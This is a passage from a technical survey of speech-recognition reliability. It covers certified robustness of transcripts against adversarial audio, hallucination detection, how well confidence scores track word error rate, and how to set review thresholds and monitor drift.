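*Center Smoothing* (2021) describes a way to certify structured outputs, such as reconstructed images, by choosing the output with the smallest median distance to the others. For transcripts, this resembles the minimum Bayes risk rule with a median instead of a mean. If more than half of the transcripts are within r edits of s, they are within 2r edits of one another, so the smallest median distance is at most 2r. At least half of all the transcripts are then within 2r edits of the chosen one, and because more than half are within r edits of s, at least one transcript meets both conditions. The chosen transcript is therefore within 3r edits of s, which limits the errors in the example to three instead of 17. Olivier and Raj mention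 that this method might give a tighter guarantee.

### How the number of copies limits the radius

The defender can't compute p exactly, so has to estimate it from a finite number of copies. As in the tests on single words, Cohen and colleagues use a small batch to pick the most common outcome and a separate, larger batch to count how often it occurs. From that count they compute a lower confidence bound on p and put it in the formula for R. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the program abstains.

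Even if all n copies agree, p could be slightly below 1. With a failure probability α, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a property with a smaller p would appear in all n copies less than a share α of the time. The largest possible radius is therefore σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, this gives:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.649 | 0.38σ |
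| 50 | 0.871 | 1.13σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |

With 16 copies, a single disagreement reduces the radius to 0.13σ, and a second leaves no certificate. Olivier and Raj found that about 50 copies was the practical limit with ROVER. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 takes ten times the computation but increases the radius by only 30%.

For a ten-second recording, 10,000 copies amount to about 28 hours of audio. Many processors can share the work because the copies are independent, but the total computation is still 10,000 times that of ordinary transcription. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on a network much smaller than today's recognisers.

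### How faint the covered perturbations are

A radius means little until we compare it with the energy of the speech. For a recording with N samples, the SNR of a perturbation exactly as large as the radius is

SNR at the radius = SNR of the added noise + 10 log₁₀ N − 20 log₁₀(R/σ)

Olivier and Raj equate σ = 0.01 with an SNR of about 10–14 dB. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second has 160,000 samples, which adds 52 dB to the SNR. Setting p = 0.9 subtracts 2 dB, so the certificate covers perturbations with an SNR of about 60–64 dB or higher. The untargeted attack that raised undefended DeepSpeech2's WER to 63% had an SNR of 35 dB. On a ten-second recording, a perturbation at that level is 17 to 28 times as large as the certified radius.

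A perturbation of size 0.0128, spread evenly over the recording, changes each sample by about 0.00003 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is roughly one step in a 16-bit audio file. The certificate therefore covers the rounding error from saving the recording in 16 bits, but few of the attacks that people have tried.

Running more copies is not a practical way to extend the certificate to a 35 dB attack. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the certificate would cover only perturbations at 52–56 dB or fainter. With the added noise at 10 dB, covering a 35 dB attack would require a radius of about 22σ, and the number of copies needed would have more than 100 digits.

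The radius is so small because random noise spreads its energy over all 160,000 samples, while the attacker can choose the most harmful direction. The added noise has a total size of about 4, more than 300 times the radius, but only a tiny part of it points in any given direction.

A defence can still resist attacks well outside its radius, because the theorem allows for the worst possible program and a real recogniser may be much more robust. Olivier and Raj's trained system with σ = 0.02 withstood targeted attacks until the perturbation reached 8 dB. Unlike the radius, that result depends on which attacks they tried.

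### Certificates for keywords

A keyword spotter chooses one answer from a short list, so the original theorem applies to it directly. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues certified a classifier with 12 possible answers on 5,074 one-second clips. They used 100 noisy copies of each clip to choose the answer and 10,000 to estimate p, with a failure probability of 0.1%:

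| σ | Correct answers with a certificate | Median radius | SNR at the median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 0.0160 | 78.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 0.0320 | 71.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |

Every median radius is 3.20σ, the maximum possible with 10,000 copies, so all the copies agreed for at least half of the clips. The classifier may have been stable over a much larger range than the certificates show. Accuracy barely changed across the four noise levels, so the researchers could probably have used stronger noise and certified louder perturbations.

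The values of σ are not comparable with Olivier and Raj's because Park and colleagues scaled every clip to the same average energy. Their figures imply an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1. On that scale, even noise with σ = 0.02 is faint, with an SNR of 34 dB.

They also certified a classifier of environmental sounds on five-second clips. The median radii were the same, but the SNRs were 7 dB higher, from 91.0 to 72.9 dB, because five times as many samples at the same average energy add 10 log₁₀ 5, or 7 dB. So at a given noise level and loudness, a longer recording gets a weaker certificate in terms of SNR. This puts full transcripts at a disadvantage, since they usually come from longer recordings than keywords do. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) applied randomised smoothing to identifying speakers, another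 task where the output is a single label and not a sequence of words.

### How preprocessing changes what is certified

A recogniser usually adjusts the waveform and converts it into frequency features before the neural network receives it. If the defender adds noise to the features, the certificate covers changes to the features. An attacker changes the waveform, and because the conversion is neither linear nor reversible, a radius for the features does not translate directly into a radius for the waveform. For environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, 68.42% of clips had a correct, certified answer with noise in the features, compared with 65.53% with noise in the waveform. These percentages cover changes to different inputs, so the higher one doesn't show that adding noise to the features is the better defence against altered recordings.

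Any step after the noise is added becomes part of the certified program. In Olivier and Raj's version with a speech-enhancement filter, for example, the certificate covers changes to the unfiltered waveform but applies to the filter and recogniser together. If the developer later removes the filter, the certificate no longer applies.

Clipping the audio after adding noise can also make certification harder. When Park and colleagues limited every noisy sample to the range from −1 to 1, the share of keyword clips with a correct, certified answer fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. Their clips had an average amplitude of 1, so much of the speech itself lay outside that range and was distorted along with the noise. Ordinary recordings already fit within the range, so the effect on them should be much smaller.

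The size of a perturbation also doesn't reliably indicate how noticeable it is. Turning the volume down by 1% changes the waveform as much as adding noise at an SNR of 40 dB. Delaying a 200-hertz tone by one sample, or 1/16,000 of a second, is equivalent to 22 dB. Nobody would hear either change, and neither should affect a recogniser's output, but both are far outside the radii calculated above. Echo and changes of speed will usually be outside them too.

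### The received recording and the original

A certificate is centred on the recording the user received. If an attacker has already changed that recording, the user wants to know what transcript the original would have produced. The two recordings differ only by the attacker's perturbation, so the certificate also covers the original if the perturbation is within the certified radius.

Suppose 99.9% of noisy copies of a received command would be transcribed as "unlock the door", and for simplicity the defender knows this figure exactly. With σ = 0.01, the radius is 0.031. If the attacker's perturbation was smaller than that, most noisy copies of the original would also have been transcribed as "unlock the door", so the attack did not change the majority output. If the perturbation was 0.3, the original lies outside the radius, and its transcript could have been anything. The defender has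 only the received recording and can't tell which case applies.

A sentence planted by an attacker can therefore have a certificate. The certificate then guarantees that further small changes to the audio won't alter that sentence, including changes that might otherwise have restored the correct one.

The certificate also covers only the smoothed system, which adds noise and takes the majority. A single ordinary run on the original may give a different transcript even if the original is well inside the radius.

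### Stable but wrong transcripts

A certified transcript can be wrong even if nobody has attacked the recording. If a recogniser consistently transcribes "depart at fifteen" as "depart at fifty", all 10,000 noisy copies may contain "fifty", and the wrong word would then get the largest radius that 10,000 copies allow. At the extreme, a useless program that outputs "thank you" for every recording would get the maximum radius every time, because its output never changes.

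Published figures for certified accuracy can obscure the fact that a certified answer may be wrong. The 92.25% that Park and colleagues report is the share of clips whose answer was both correct and certified, and they needed the correct answers to compute it. A user without the correct answers couldn't tell which certified answers were wrong.

Hallucinations are a particularly serious kind of error because the text can be fluent but have no basis in the audio. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods detect them in transcripts from Whisper large-v3. They used 3,611 transcripts of speech from company earnings calls, of which human annotators had marked 858 (23.8%) as containing a hallucination. Many of the other errors were ordinary mishearings, which the detectors were not supposed to flag.

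The researchers compared three kinds of detector. The first used features of the text, such as characters per second and predictability under a language model. The second was a large language model given the transcript and instructions describing Whisper's typical hallucinations. The third was a small network trained on the internal states of Whisper's decoder as it generated each token. They also tried three scores that Whisper itself computes: the average log probability of the text, how much the text can be compressed (which reveals repetition), and the probability that the audio contains no speech.

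They summarised the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated transcripts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1 without a reference | F1 with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own three scores | 23.6% | – |
| Language model | 32.8% | 58.7% |
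| Text features | 37.7% | 62.8% |
| Decoder states | 62.1% | – |
| Decoder states and text features | – | 68.3% |

Whisper's own scores were almost useless. The test results imply that about 15–18% of the test transcripts were hallucinated, so flagging every transcript would have given an F1 of 26–30%. The decoder states were by far the best source that needed no reference. (One passage gives their F1 as 65.5%, but this matches the cross-validation result, not the final test.) The detector that used them still missed a third of the hallucinations, and 42% of its alarms were false. It also needs access to the recogniser's internals, which a commercial transcription service may not provide.

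Short insertions were the hardest to find. The three main detectors, including the versions with a reference, all missed the same 12% of hallucinations, and nearly all of these were single function words such as "was" or "the". The decoder-state detector's recall rose to 75% for recordings over eight seconds.

Jasiński and colleagues did not test whether hallucinations persist when noise is added, so their results don't show how many would get a certificate. Some probably would, because Whisper outputs certain stock phrases when there is no speech, and a silent stretch with noise added still contains no speech. Searching for known stock phrases was barely better than chance at detecting hallucinations without a reference, probably because people also say them.

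### Whether certificates improve security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a system secure. Their central objection, "detection without distinction", is that both clean and attacked inputs can have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has altered the input. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they lie closer to the point where the output changes, but they treat this as a rule of thumb with no theoretical support. In their view, the only reliable information a user can act on is that an input has no certificate.

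A missing certificate, like a detector's alarm, is a reason to check the recording, but it doesn't prove an attack. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can deliberately make the copies give different results so that the program often abstains.

Cullen and colleagues' other main concern is that users may expect too much from the word "guarantee". A company that believes its system is certified against attacks may neglect other protections, although the certificate covers only one kind of change up to a certain size. They call this risk "security theatre". They also warn that an attacker who can see the radius learns not to search within it for a successful perturbation, so they advise showing certificates only to trusted people. Secrecy helps less against attackers who can estimate the radius independently because they have the same model and know σ.

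Advocates of certificates point to the poor record of other defences, such as the 13 that Tramer and colleagues defeated. A valid certificate can't fail in this way, because its proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues accept this advantage. They also consider the arguments that partial protection is better than none and that researchers write for technical readers who understand the limits. They reply that the claims eventually reach readers who don't understand the limits, and that false confidence could do more harm than the partial protection does good.

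A certificate's usefulness depends on whether the user has independent reason to believe that perturbations are smaller than the radius. The user may have such a reason for rounding errors in a digital channel, but rarely for an attack, because an attacker can use a larger perturbation. For ordinary dictation, the radius is so small that calling a transcript "certified against attack" would mislead most readers, even if the mathematics were correct. The label is easier to justify for a device that recognises a dozen short commands, because its recordings are short and its developers can train it to tolerate strong noise.

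### Tests with and without a radius

A test on noisy copies is a formal certificate only if it comes with a perturbation bound. Rejecting p ≤ 1/2 for a word in the earlier betting test implies a positive radius, but that radius could be arbitrarily close to zero.

To certify a chosen radius R, the defender can test a stricter hypothesis, p ≤ Φ(R/σ) instead of p ≤ 1/2. The following numbers of appearances in a row are enough at 95% confidence, if the bettor always stakes half the maximum:

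| Radius | Hypothesis to reject | Appearances in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | p ≤ 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.5σ | p ≤ 0.69 | 15 |
| σ | p ≤ 0.84 | 34 |
| 2σ | p ≤ 0.98 | 259 |

The same method works for exclusion, with "the word is missing" as the property. Rejecting the corresponding hypothesis shows that no perturbation smaller than R could make the word appear in most noisy copies. As in the earlier tests, the defender has to align every copy to the same fixed text.

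The abstract for the "certification-inspired" audit and tournament gives no perturbation bound, so the audit's word-level decisions are best read as evidence of stability at the noise level used. A formal claim would specify the property, the noise level, where the noise is added, the radius and the failure probability. For example, if "heat" appears in the transcripts of 15 noisy copies in a row at σ = 0.01, we can claim with 95% confidence that most transcripts of noisy copies would still contain "heat" after any change to the waveform smaller than 0.005.

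## Checking how well confidence tracks word error rate and deciding what to review

To decide which of the day's 500 transcripts a person should check, a clinic needs a score for each transcript, not a certificate for one word, and evidence that low-scoring transcripts have high WERs.

### From word scores to an utterance score

There are four common ways to combine the confidences c₁ … cₙ of the words in an utterance:

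- the mean, (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n;
- the minimum;
- the cumulative uncertainty, U = −(ln c₁ + … + ln cₙ), which is higher for more doubtful transcripts;
- the length-normalised log probability, −U / n.

Here are three transcripts in which every word has a confidence of 0.95, except for one word at 0.60 in A and in B. Suppose that this word is wrong and all the others are right:

| Transcript | Words | WER | Mean | Minimum | Cumulative uncertainty | Log probability per word |
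|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one word at 0.60 | 4 | 25% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| B, one word at 0.60 | 20 | 5% | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.49 | −0.07 |
| C, no doubtful word | 20 | 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The mean and the length-normalised score rank the three transcripts correctly. Cumulative uncertainty ranks A, the worst transcript, first, because it grows with every word, even a fairly certain one. The minimum doesn't distinguish A from B. It also tends to be lower for longer transcripts, which have more chances to include a low-scoring word. If each word independently has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.6, then 19% of four-word utterances and 64% of 20-word ones will contain at least one such word.

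The mean has the opposite weakness, because one very doubtful word barely lowers it in a long text. A 100-word note with 99 words at 0.99 and a drug dose at 0.10 has a mean of 0.981, slightly higher than a note with every word at 0.98. The mean is therefore more useful for estimating WER, and the minimum for judging whether a transcript contains any error. Neither score reflects words that are missing from the transcript.

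### Predicting WER directly

Another approach is to train a model to predict the WER itself from the audio and the transcript. Ahmed Ali and Steve Renals introduced such a predictor, e-WER, in 2018. *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (2020) describes its successor, e-WER2, which predicts the WER of each sentence and adds up the results to estimate the WER of a whole collection. One version of e-WER2 works without access to the recogniser. NoRefER, from 2023, ranks transcripts by quality using a pair of identical networks trained on candidate transcripts, but it does not estimate how many errors they contain.

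Later predictors use large pretrained networks. Fe-WER, from *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (2023), averages pretrained representations of the speech and of the transcript, then passes both averages to a small network that estimates the WER. *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation* (Park, Chen and Hain, 2024) describes a predictor designed to work with any recogniser. It was trained on artificial errors, made by replacing words in correct transcripts with similar-sounding or more common ones. The predictor did best when the WER of this training material was close to that of the test recordings, so a developer needs a rough estimate of the test WER when creating the training data.

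The largest recent test is by Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*. Their predictor has two inputs. One is the similarity between the audio and the transcript, measured with a network that maps speech and text to comparable vectors. The other is the WER of the transcript when the output of a strong second recogniser, the proxy, stands in for the reference. They trained a separate predictor for each of about 40 recognisers on ordinary test collections, then applied it to kinds of speech it had not seen. These are some of the actual and predicted WERs:

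| Recogniser | Medical consultations | Air traffic control | Accented parliamentary speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 18.7%, predicted 12.0% | 64.7%, predicted 73.9% | 19.2%, predicted 18.1% |
| NVIDIA Canary 1B | 16.2%, predicted 13.4% | 30.4%, predicted 35.5% | 23.2%, predicted 12.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 44.7%, predicted 47.1% | 68.4%, predicted 74.0% | 29.9%, predicted 36.5% |
| SpeechLLM 1.5B | 42.0%, predicted 41.8% | 121.1%, predicted 125.4% | 157.0%, predicted 59.3% |

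The predictions separate easy collections from very hard ones, but they are too rough to choose between good recognisers. On the parliamentary speech, they favoured Canary over Whisper by six points, but Canary was less accurate. The prediction for Canary was off by 11 points here and the one for SpeechLLM by 98, although Waheed and colleagues say all their predictions are within single digits of the true value.

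On the same speech, the predicted error rates were too low for all eleven NVIDIA recognisers and too high for every wav2vec 2.0 model. That would happen if the proxy was usually another NVIDIA system, because related recognisers share errors, and errors shared with the proxy would be counted as correct.

*Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) tests a newer approach that predicts reliability from the internal states of an audio language model. The task was to sort recordings into four WER classes. When the speech, noise and room acoustics differed from the training data, Fe-WER's accuracy fell by 5.36 percentage points, while the new predictor's fell less. Even classifying recordings by their exact SNR was right only 65% of the time on familiar data and 61% on new data, so measuring the noise is a poor substitute for checking the transcript.

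Li and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their score, READ, comes from a text-to-speech model, which normally produces a sequence of speech tokens y₁ … y_T from a text x. They feed it the tokens of the actual recording and add up how improbable the model finds them given the candidate transcript:

READ = −Σ ln P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁)

A wrong word raises the score around the point where the speaker said something else. A missing word should also raise it, since it leaves sound with no matching text, but Li and colleagues have not yet tested how well READ distinguishes the types of error.

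Choosing the candidate with the lowest READ from Whisper's five cut WER on Switchboard from 15.02% to 11.93%, about two thirds of the reduction possible by always choosing the best candidate. On clean audiobooks, it achieved only a sixth of the possible reduction. READ is a sum over the whole recording, so it can compare candidates for the same recording, but a long recording will score worse than a short one regardless of quality.

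### Measured correlations

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, made the broadest comparison of confidence with WER across recognisers in use. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers and compared the mean word confidence of each transcript with its WER. They also tested how well a threshold on word confidence finds errors:

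| Recogniser | WER | Mean confidence | Spearman ρ | Errors found | Flagged words that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | −0.88 | 60% | 52% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | −0.84 | 59% | 55% |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | −0.78 | 41% | 54% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | −0.73 | 64% | 49% |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | −0.64 | 56% | 52% |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | −0.63 | 50% | 49% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | −0.61 | 54% | 48% |
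| Google | 24% | 0.94 | −0.57 | 50% | 41% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | −0.42 | 36% | 46% |

For every recogniser, transcripts with lower confidence tended to have a higher WER, but this relation was much stronger for some recognisers than for others. Whisper and Google had the same mean confidence although Google made three times as many errors, so a confidence threshold chosen for one recogniser is meaningless for another.

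Confidence was much less useful for finding the errors within a transcript. Flagging low-confidence words missed about half of the errors, and about half of the flags were false alarms. These figures overstate how well flagging works, because Kuhn and colleagues used the reference to choose the best threshold for each transcript and left out 7,489 deletions. Sorting transcripts by mean confidence might therefore work reasonably well, but reading only the flagged words would miss too many errors.

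In *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR*, Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence tracks WER in diffusion recognisers, a newer kind that starts with a row of masked tokens and fills in several at a time, in any order, over a number of rounds. They calculated the cumulative uncertainty of the whole text from each token's probability in the round when the recogniser fixed it. The Spearman correlation between this score and WER was 0.627 on 2,620 clean LibriSpeech utterances and 0.672 on 2,939 harder ones. The correlation is positive because the score measures uncertainty rather than confidence.

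It is unclear how much of this correlation comes from length. Longer utterances have higher cumulative uncertainty and are more likely to contain at least one error. The study does not give the correlation for uncertainty per token.

Yeo and colleagues warn that cumulative uncertainty may not track WER in the same way under other decoding settings. They measured their correlations at a setting that gave a WER of 3.51% on clean speech. Fixing all 128 tokens in one round was much faster but raised the WER to 14.50%. With one round, the recogniser assigns each probability before any neighbouring word is known, so the probabilities mean something different. A developer who changes the decoding speed therefore needs to measure the correlation again.

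Correlations from short, easy utterances are also hard to compare with those from long recordings. Many short utterances have a WER of exactly zero, and no score can rank these ties correctly. If a share z of the utterances has no errors and all the others have different WERs, the strongest possible correlation is about

|ρ| = √(1 − z³)

The highest possible ρ is 0.89 when 60% of the transcripts are perfect and 0.70 when 80% are. Kuhn's three-minute recordings probably produce few perfect transcripts, so a stronger correlation is possible. A reported change in ρ, such as the one Cullen and colleagues claim for their tournament, is therefore hard to judge without knowing the lengths of the recordings and the share of perfect transcripts.

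### Emotion, accents and unfamiliar speech

The relation can break down between kinds of speech even if it holds within each. Yeo and colleagues trained their recogniser only on audiobooks and then tried it on other recordings:

| Speech | Tokens with confidence of at least 0.90 | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 94.8% | 3.04% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 89.2% | 6.34% |
| TED talks | 93.8% | 10.96% |
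| Meetings | 76.3% | 25.78% |

Confidence fell sharply on meetings, as it should. But the recogniser was more confident on TED talks than on the harder audiobooks, although it made many more errors on them. (The two columns come from different decoding settings.)

Li's doctoral thesis, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2025), compares confidence across emotions in recordings of actors. Averaged over four recognisers, WER was lowest for angry speech (22.8%) and highest for happy speech (38.9%). Confidence was correspondingly higher for angry speech than for happy speech. In utterances of up to ten words, one recogniser's mean confidence was 0.91 for anger and 0.80 for happiness. These group averages don't show whether, within each emotion, confidence is lower for the worse transcripts.

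Length mattered about as much as emotion. The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser had a WER of 46.4% on utterances of up to ten words and about 25% on the longest. The other recogniser's confidence rose with length from 0.81 to 0.89 for neutral speech but stayed at about 0.90 for angry speech. A standard calibration step removed most of the differences between lengths and emotions. It also reduced the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong words from 0.25 to 0.09, so a threshold chosen before calibration would no longer work.

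Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, separate errors due to poor sound from errors due to unfamiliar content, such as jargon, names and accents. They trained small detectors on the internal states of an NVIDIA recogniser and compared them with Laptev and Ginsburg's entropy score at the same rate of false alarms:

| Cause of the errors | Found by entropy | Found by the trained detectors |
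|---|---|---|
| Noise, echo and lost audio | 41.57% | 52.26% |
| Unfamiliar content on clean recordings | 23.66% | 57.96% |

Entropy missed more than three quarters of the errors on unfamiliar content. A recording of a new drug name in a quiet room can therefore get a good score even when the transcript is wrong. The trained detectors found 70% of wrong tokens in financial calls but only 48% in accented speech. A separate detector for missing words found 56% of them on average, but only 24% in recordings with an echo.

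### Agreement between recognisers as a score

If two recognisers transcribe a recording differently, at least one of them is wrong. The difference even gives a minimum number of errors. Let d(A, B) be the number of word edits between transcripts A and B, and R the unknown reference. Then

d(A, B) ≤ d(A, R) + d(B, R)

If transcripts A and B are four edits apart, they contain at least four errors in total, and at least one of them has two or more. Agreement sets no upper limit on errors, because two identical transcripts can share any number of them.

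In the predictor by Waheed and colleagues, agreement with a proxy recogniser was far more useful than similarity between the audio and text. With both inputs, the predictor's estimate of the number of wrong words in an utterance was off by 1.03 words on average. Removing the similarity input raised this error to 1.04, while removing the proxy raised it to 3.13. Using five proxies instead of one lowered the error from 1.03 to 0.93. When the only proxy was a poor recogniser with an average WER of 51%, the error was 2.03, about the same as for a predictor modelled on e-WER3, the 2023 version of e-WER.

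OpenMOSS's *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes using agreement between recognisers to filter an audio model's training data, which came from many sources. The developers had several recognisers, including Qwen3-Omni, Qwen3-ASR and FunASR Nano, transcribe each segment. They computed the WER between the transcripts, kept segments where it was low, and discarded those with significant disagreement. They also checked that a program working from the text and another working from the sound identified the same language.

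Such a filter suits training data, where discarding a good segment does little harm, but it is less suitable for a user who needs every recording transcribed. Two of the three named recognisers belong to the same Qwen family, so they may well produce the same wrong word. The filter also tends to remove speech with accents, dialects and rare words, because recognisers disagree most on these, so a model trained on the remaining data will have fewer examples of them.

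Agreement between models may add little to a recogniser's own scores for marking individual uncertain words. *Pisets* (2026), which presents a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, compares several ways to mark such words and finds that no method based on disagreement between models reliably did better than Whisper's own scores. This does not contradict Waheed and colleagues, because their predictor estimates the number of errors in an utterance and does not have to locate them.

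### What a correlation can hide

Halving every confidence leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged but ruins calibration. Suppose each of 1,000 transcripts has a stated 99.5% chance of containing no serious error, and 995 of them contain none. The calibration error is zero, but halving the stated chance to 49.75% raises the error to almost 50 points.

The difference matters when a decision depends on the value of the score. If a review costs £2 and always finds any serious error, preventing an average loss of £200, then any transcript with more than a 1% chance of such an error is worth reviewing. Under this rule, all 1,000 transcripts would be accepted using the original scores, but all would be reviewed using the halved scores.

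Pooling easy and hard recordings can also produce a correlation that exists in neither group. Here are four recordings from a quiet office and four from a busy street:

| Office: confidence | Office: WER | Street: confidence | Street: WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4% | 0.74 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 2% | 0.73 | 30% |
| 0.96 | 5% | 0.72 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0.71 | 32% |

Within each group, ρ is 0. For all eight together it is −0.76, because confidence differs between office and street recordings. A company that transcribes only street interviews could not use this score to choose which ones to review, despite the pooled correlation.

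A correlation can likewise be strong overall but weak within one group. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) correlates the WER of several recognisers with how often a financial voice assistant then carried out exactly the right command, rather than with confidence. The correlation was −0.93 across all accents but −0.29 for Scottish speakers, mainly because one recogniser had an unusually high WER on their speech. Anyone evaluating confidence should therefore report the correlation separately for each accent, noise level and type of recording.

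### Risk and coverage

A correlation does not tell a user how many transcripts are safe to accept. For that, we can sort the transcripts by score and accept those above a threshold t:

coverage(t) = accepted transcripts / all transcripts

risk(t) = accepted transcripts with an error / accepted transcripts

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The user must decide what counts as an error, which might be any wrong word or only a serious one, such as a changed dose. Suppose ten transcripts are sorted from highest to lowest score, and the sixth, ninth and tenth contain serious errors. The risk is 0% if the user accepts the top five, 17% for the top six and 30% for all ten. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the risk would be about 30% at every coverage.

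*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) summarizes this curve by the area under it, which averages over all thresholds, and by the largest coverage that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. The second measure is more useful for setting a threshold.

Like a correlation, a curve computed from pooled data can mislead. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that pooling predictions whose confidences were scaled with different temperatures can noticeably change the area under the curve. Mixing transcripts from two recognisers would have the same effect.

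The curve works for whole transcripts but not for removing doubtful words from a long one, because it is unclear how to compute WER when some words no longer count. For lectures, *Pisets* therefore measures the share of words marked uncertain and the share of wrong words that are marked. These measures can still make a system that leaves out difficult words look better than it is, because missing words can't be marked.

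Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, provide real points on such curves. They transcribed Dutch and English children with two versions of Whisper, one adapted to child speech. When children read aloud, the program accepted a transcript only if it matched the text they were supposed to read. For conversation, a language model had to judge that the transcript contained no odd or repeated words. A stricter rule also required both versions of Whisper to give the same text. Risk here is the share of accepted utterances with any error:

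| Speech | Accept everything | One recogniser and the check | Both recognisers and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, reading | risk 24.3% | coverage 42.1%, risk 2.8% | coverage 26.6%, risk 1.7% |
| English, reading | risk 29.4% | coverage 70.6%, risk 2.2% | coverage 55.9%, risk 1.6% |
| Dutch, conversation | risk 24.7% | coverage 79.4%, risk 11.1% | coverage 40.5%, risk 2.6% |
| English, conversation | risk 32.0% | coverage 48.0%, risk 14.0% | coverage 21.0%, risk 2.0% |

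The first two columns are for the version of Whisper that was more accurate on that speech. In conversation, requiring agreement cut the risk to between a quarter and a seventh but cut coverage by about half. A teacher would still have to check 60% to 79% of the conversation. The study did not compare these rules with a simple threshold on Whisper's confidence, so it is unclear how much the extra recogniser and the language model help.

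The accepted utterances are also not typical of the children's speech. More than half of the Dutch reading utterances contained a reading mistake, and the check is meant to reject all of them, even if Whisper transcribed the mistake perfectly. A researcher studying how children learn to read would lose the most interesting recordings.

### Setting a threshold and bounding the remaining errors

Scores behave differently on new speech, so the user should choose a threshold using recordings from the deployment. The user takes a random sample of these, has people listen to each recording and mark serious errors, and computes the risk at each threshold. The best threshold is the one that gives the largest coverage while keeping the risk below the target.

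This estimate needs enough data at the chosen threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting a risk based on fewer than 50 accepted items. The 2.0% for English conversation corresponds to about three errors in roughly 150 accepted utterances, which is still few enough that the true risk could be as high as 5%.

As with single words, the user has to check the choice on fresh data. The user draws transcripts at random from those the system accepts, and people check them against the audio. If the true share of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so after a clean check of 300 we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of accepted transcripts have a serious error. Finding some errors raises the limit:

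| Serious errors in 300 accepted transcripts | 95% upper limit on the share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

This limit applies directly to the accepted transcripts, unlike a conformal guarantee. It holds for any recogniser or score, provided you choose the transcripts to check at random. Checking the first 300 of the month, or the 300 shortest, would not support it.

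With an upper limit of 1%, a service that accepts 100,000 transcripts a month could still have serious errors in 1,000 of them. The limit also applies only to the average over all speakers. If 15 of the 300 recordings have Scottish speakers and none of the 15 contains a serious error, the upper limit for that group is 18%. A user who suspects that one group has a higher error rate has to sample that group separately.

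Some transcripts should go to a person whatever their score, such as those that trigger an attack alarm.

### Drift and spot checks

The limit applies only to the period and recordings the sample came from. Later, a clinic may buy new microphones, start prescribing a new drug or take on patients with other accents, and the provider may update the recogniser. Some of these changes show up even without reference transcripts, because the share of accepted transcripts moves from, say, 70% to 50%, the mean confidence falls, or a second recogniser disagrees more often. Any clear change in these figures, including an apparent improvement, is a reason to label a new sample and reset the threshold.

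Other changes don't affect the confidence scores. A recogniser can misspell a new drug name every time with high confidence, and a related recogniser may produce the same misspelling. Transcripts with such an error are all accepted, so reviewing only the rejected ones would never reveal it. People therefore have to keep checking a random sample of the accepted transcripts.

The betting test used for single words can also show when these checks have found too many errors. Here it tests the hypothesis that at most 1% of accepted transcripts have a serious error. The wealth starts at 1, and each check multiplies it by 4 if the transcript has a serious error and by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97, if it doesn't. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the expected factor is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1, so the wealth stays the same on average.

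The wealth reaches 20 if the first 40 checks include three serious errors, or the first 86 include four. As long as the error rate stays at or below 1%, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the clinic can check a few transcripts every day and look at the wealth each time. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the alarm typically comes after somewhat more than 100 checks. A long good period shrinks the wealth and delays a later alarm, so it makes sense to restart at 1 every month or so, though each restart adds a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

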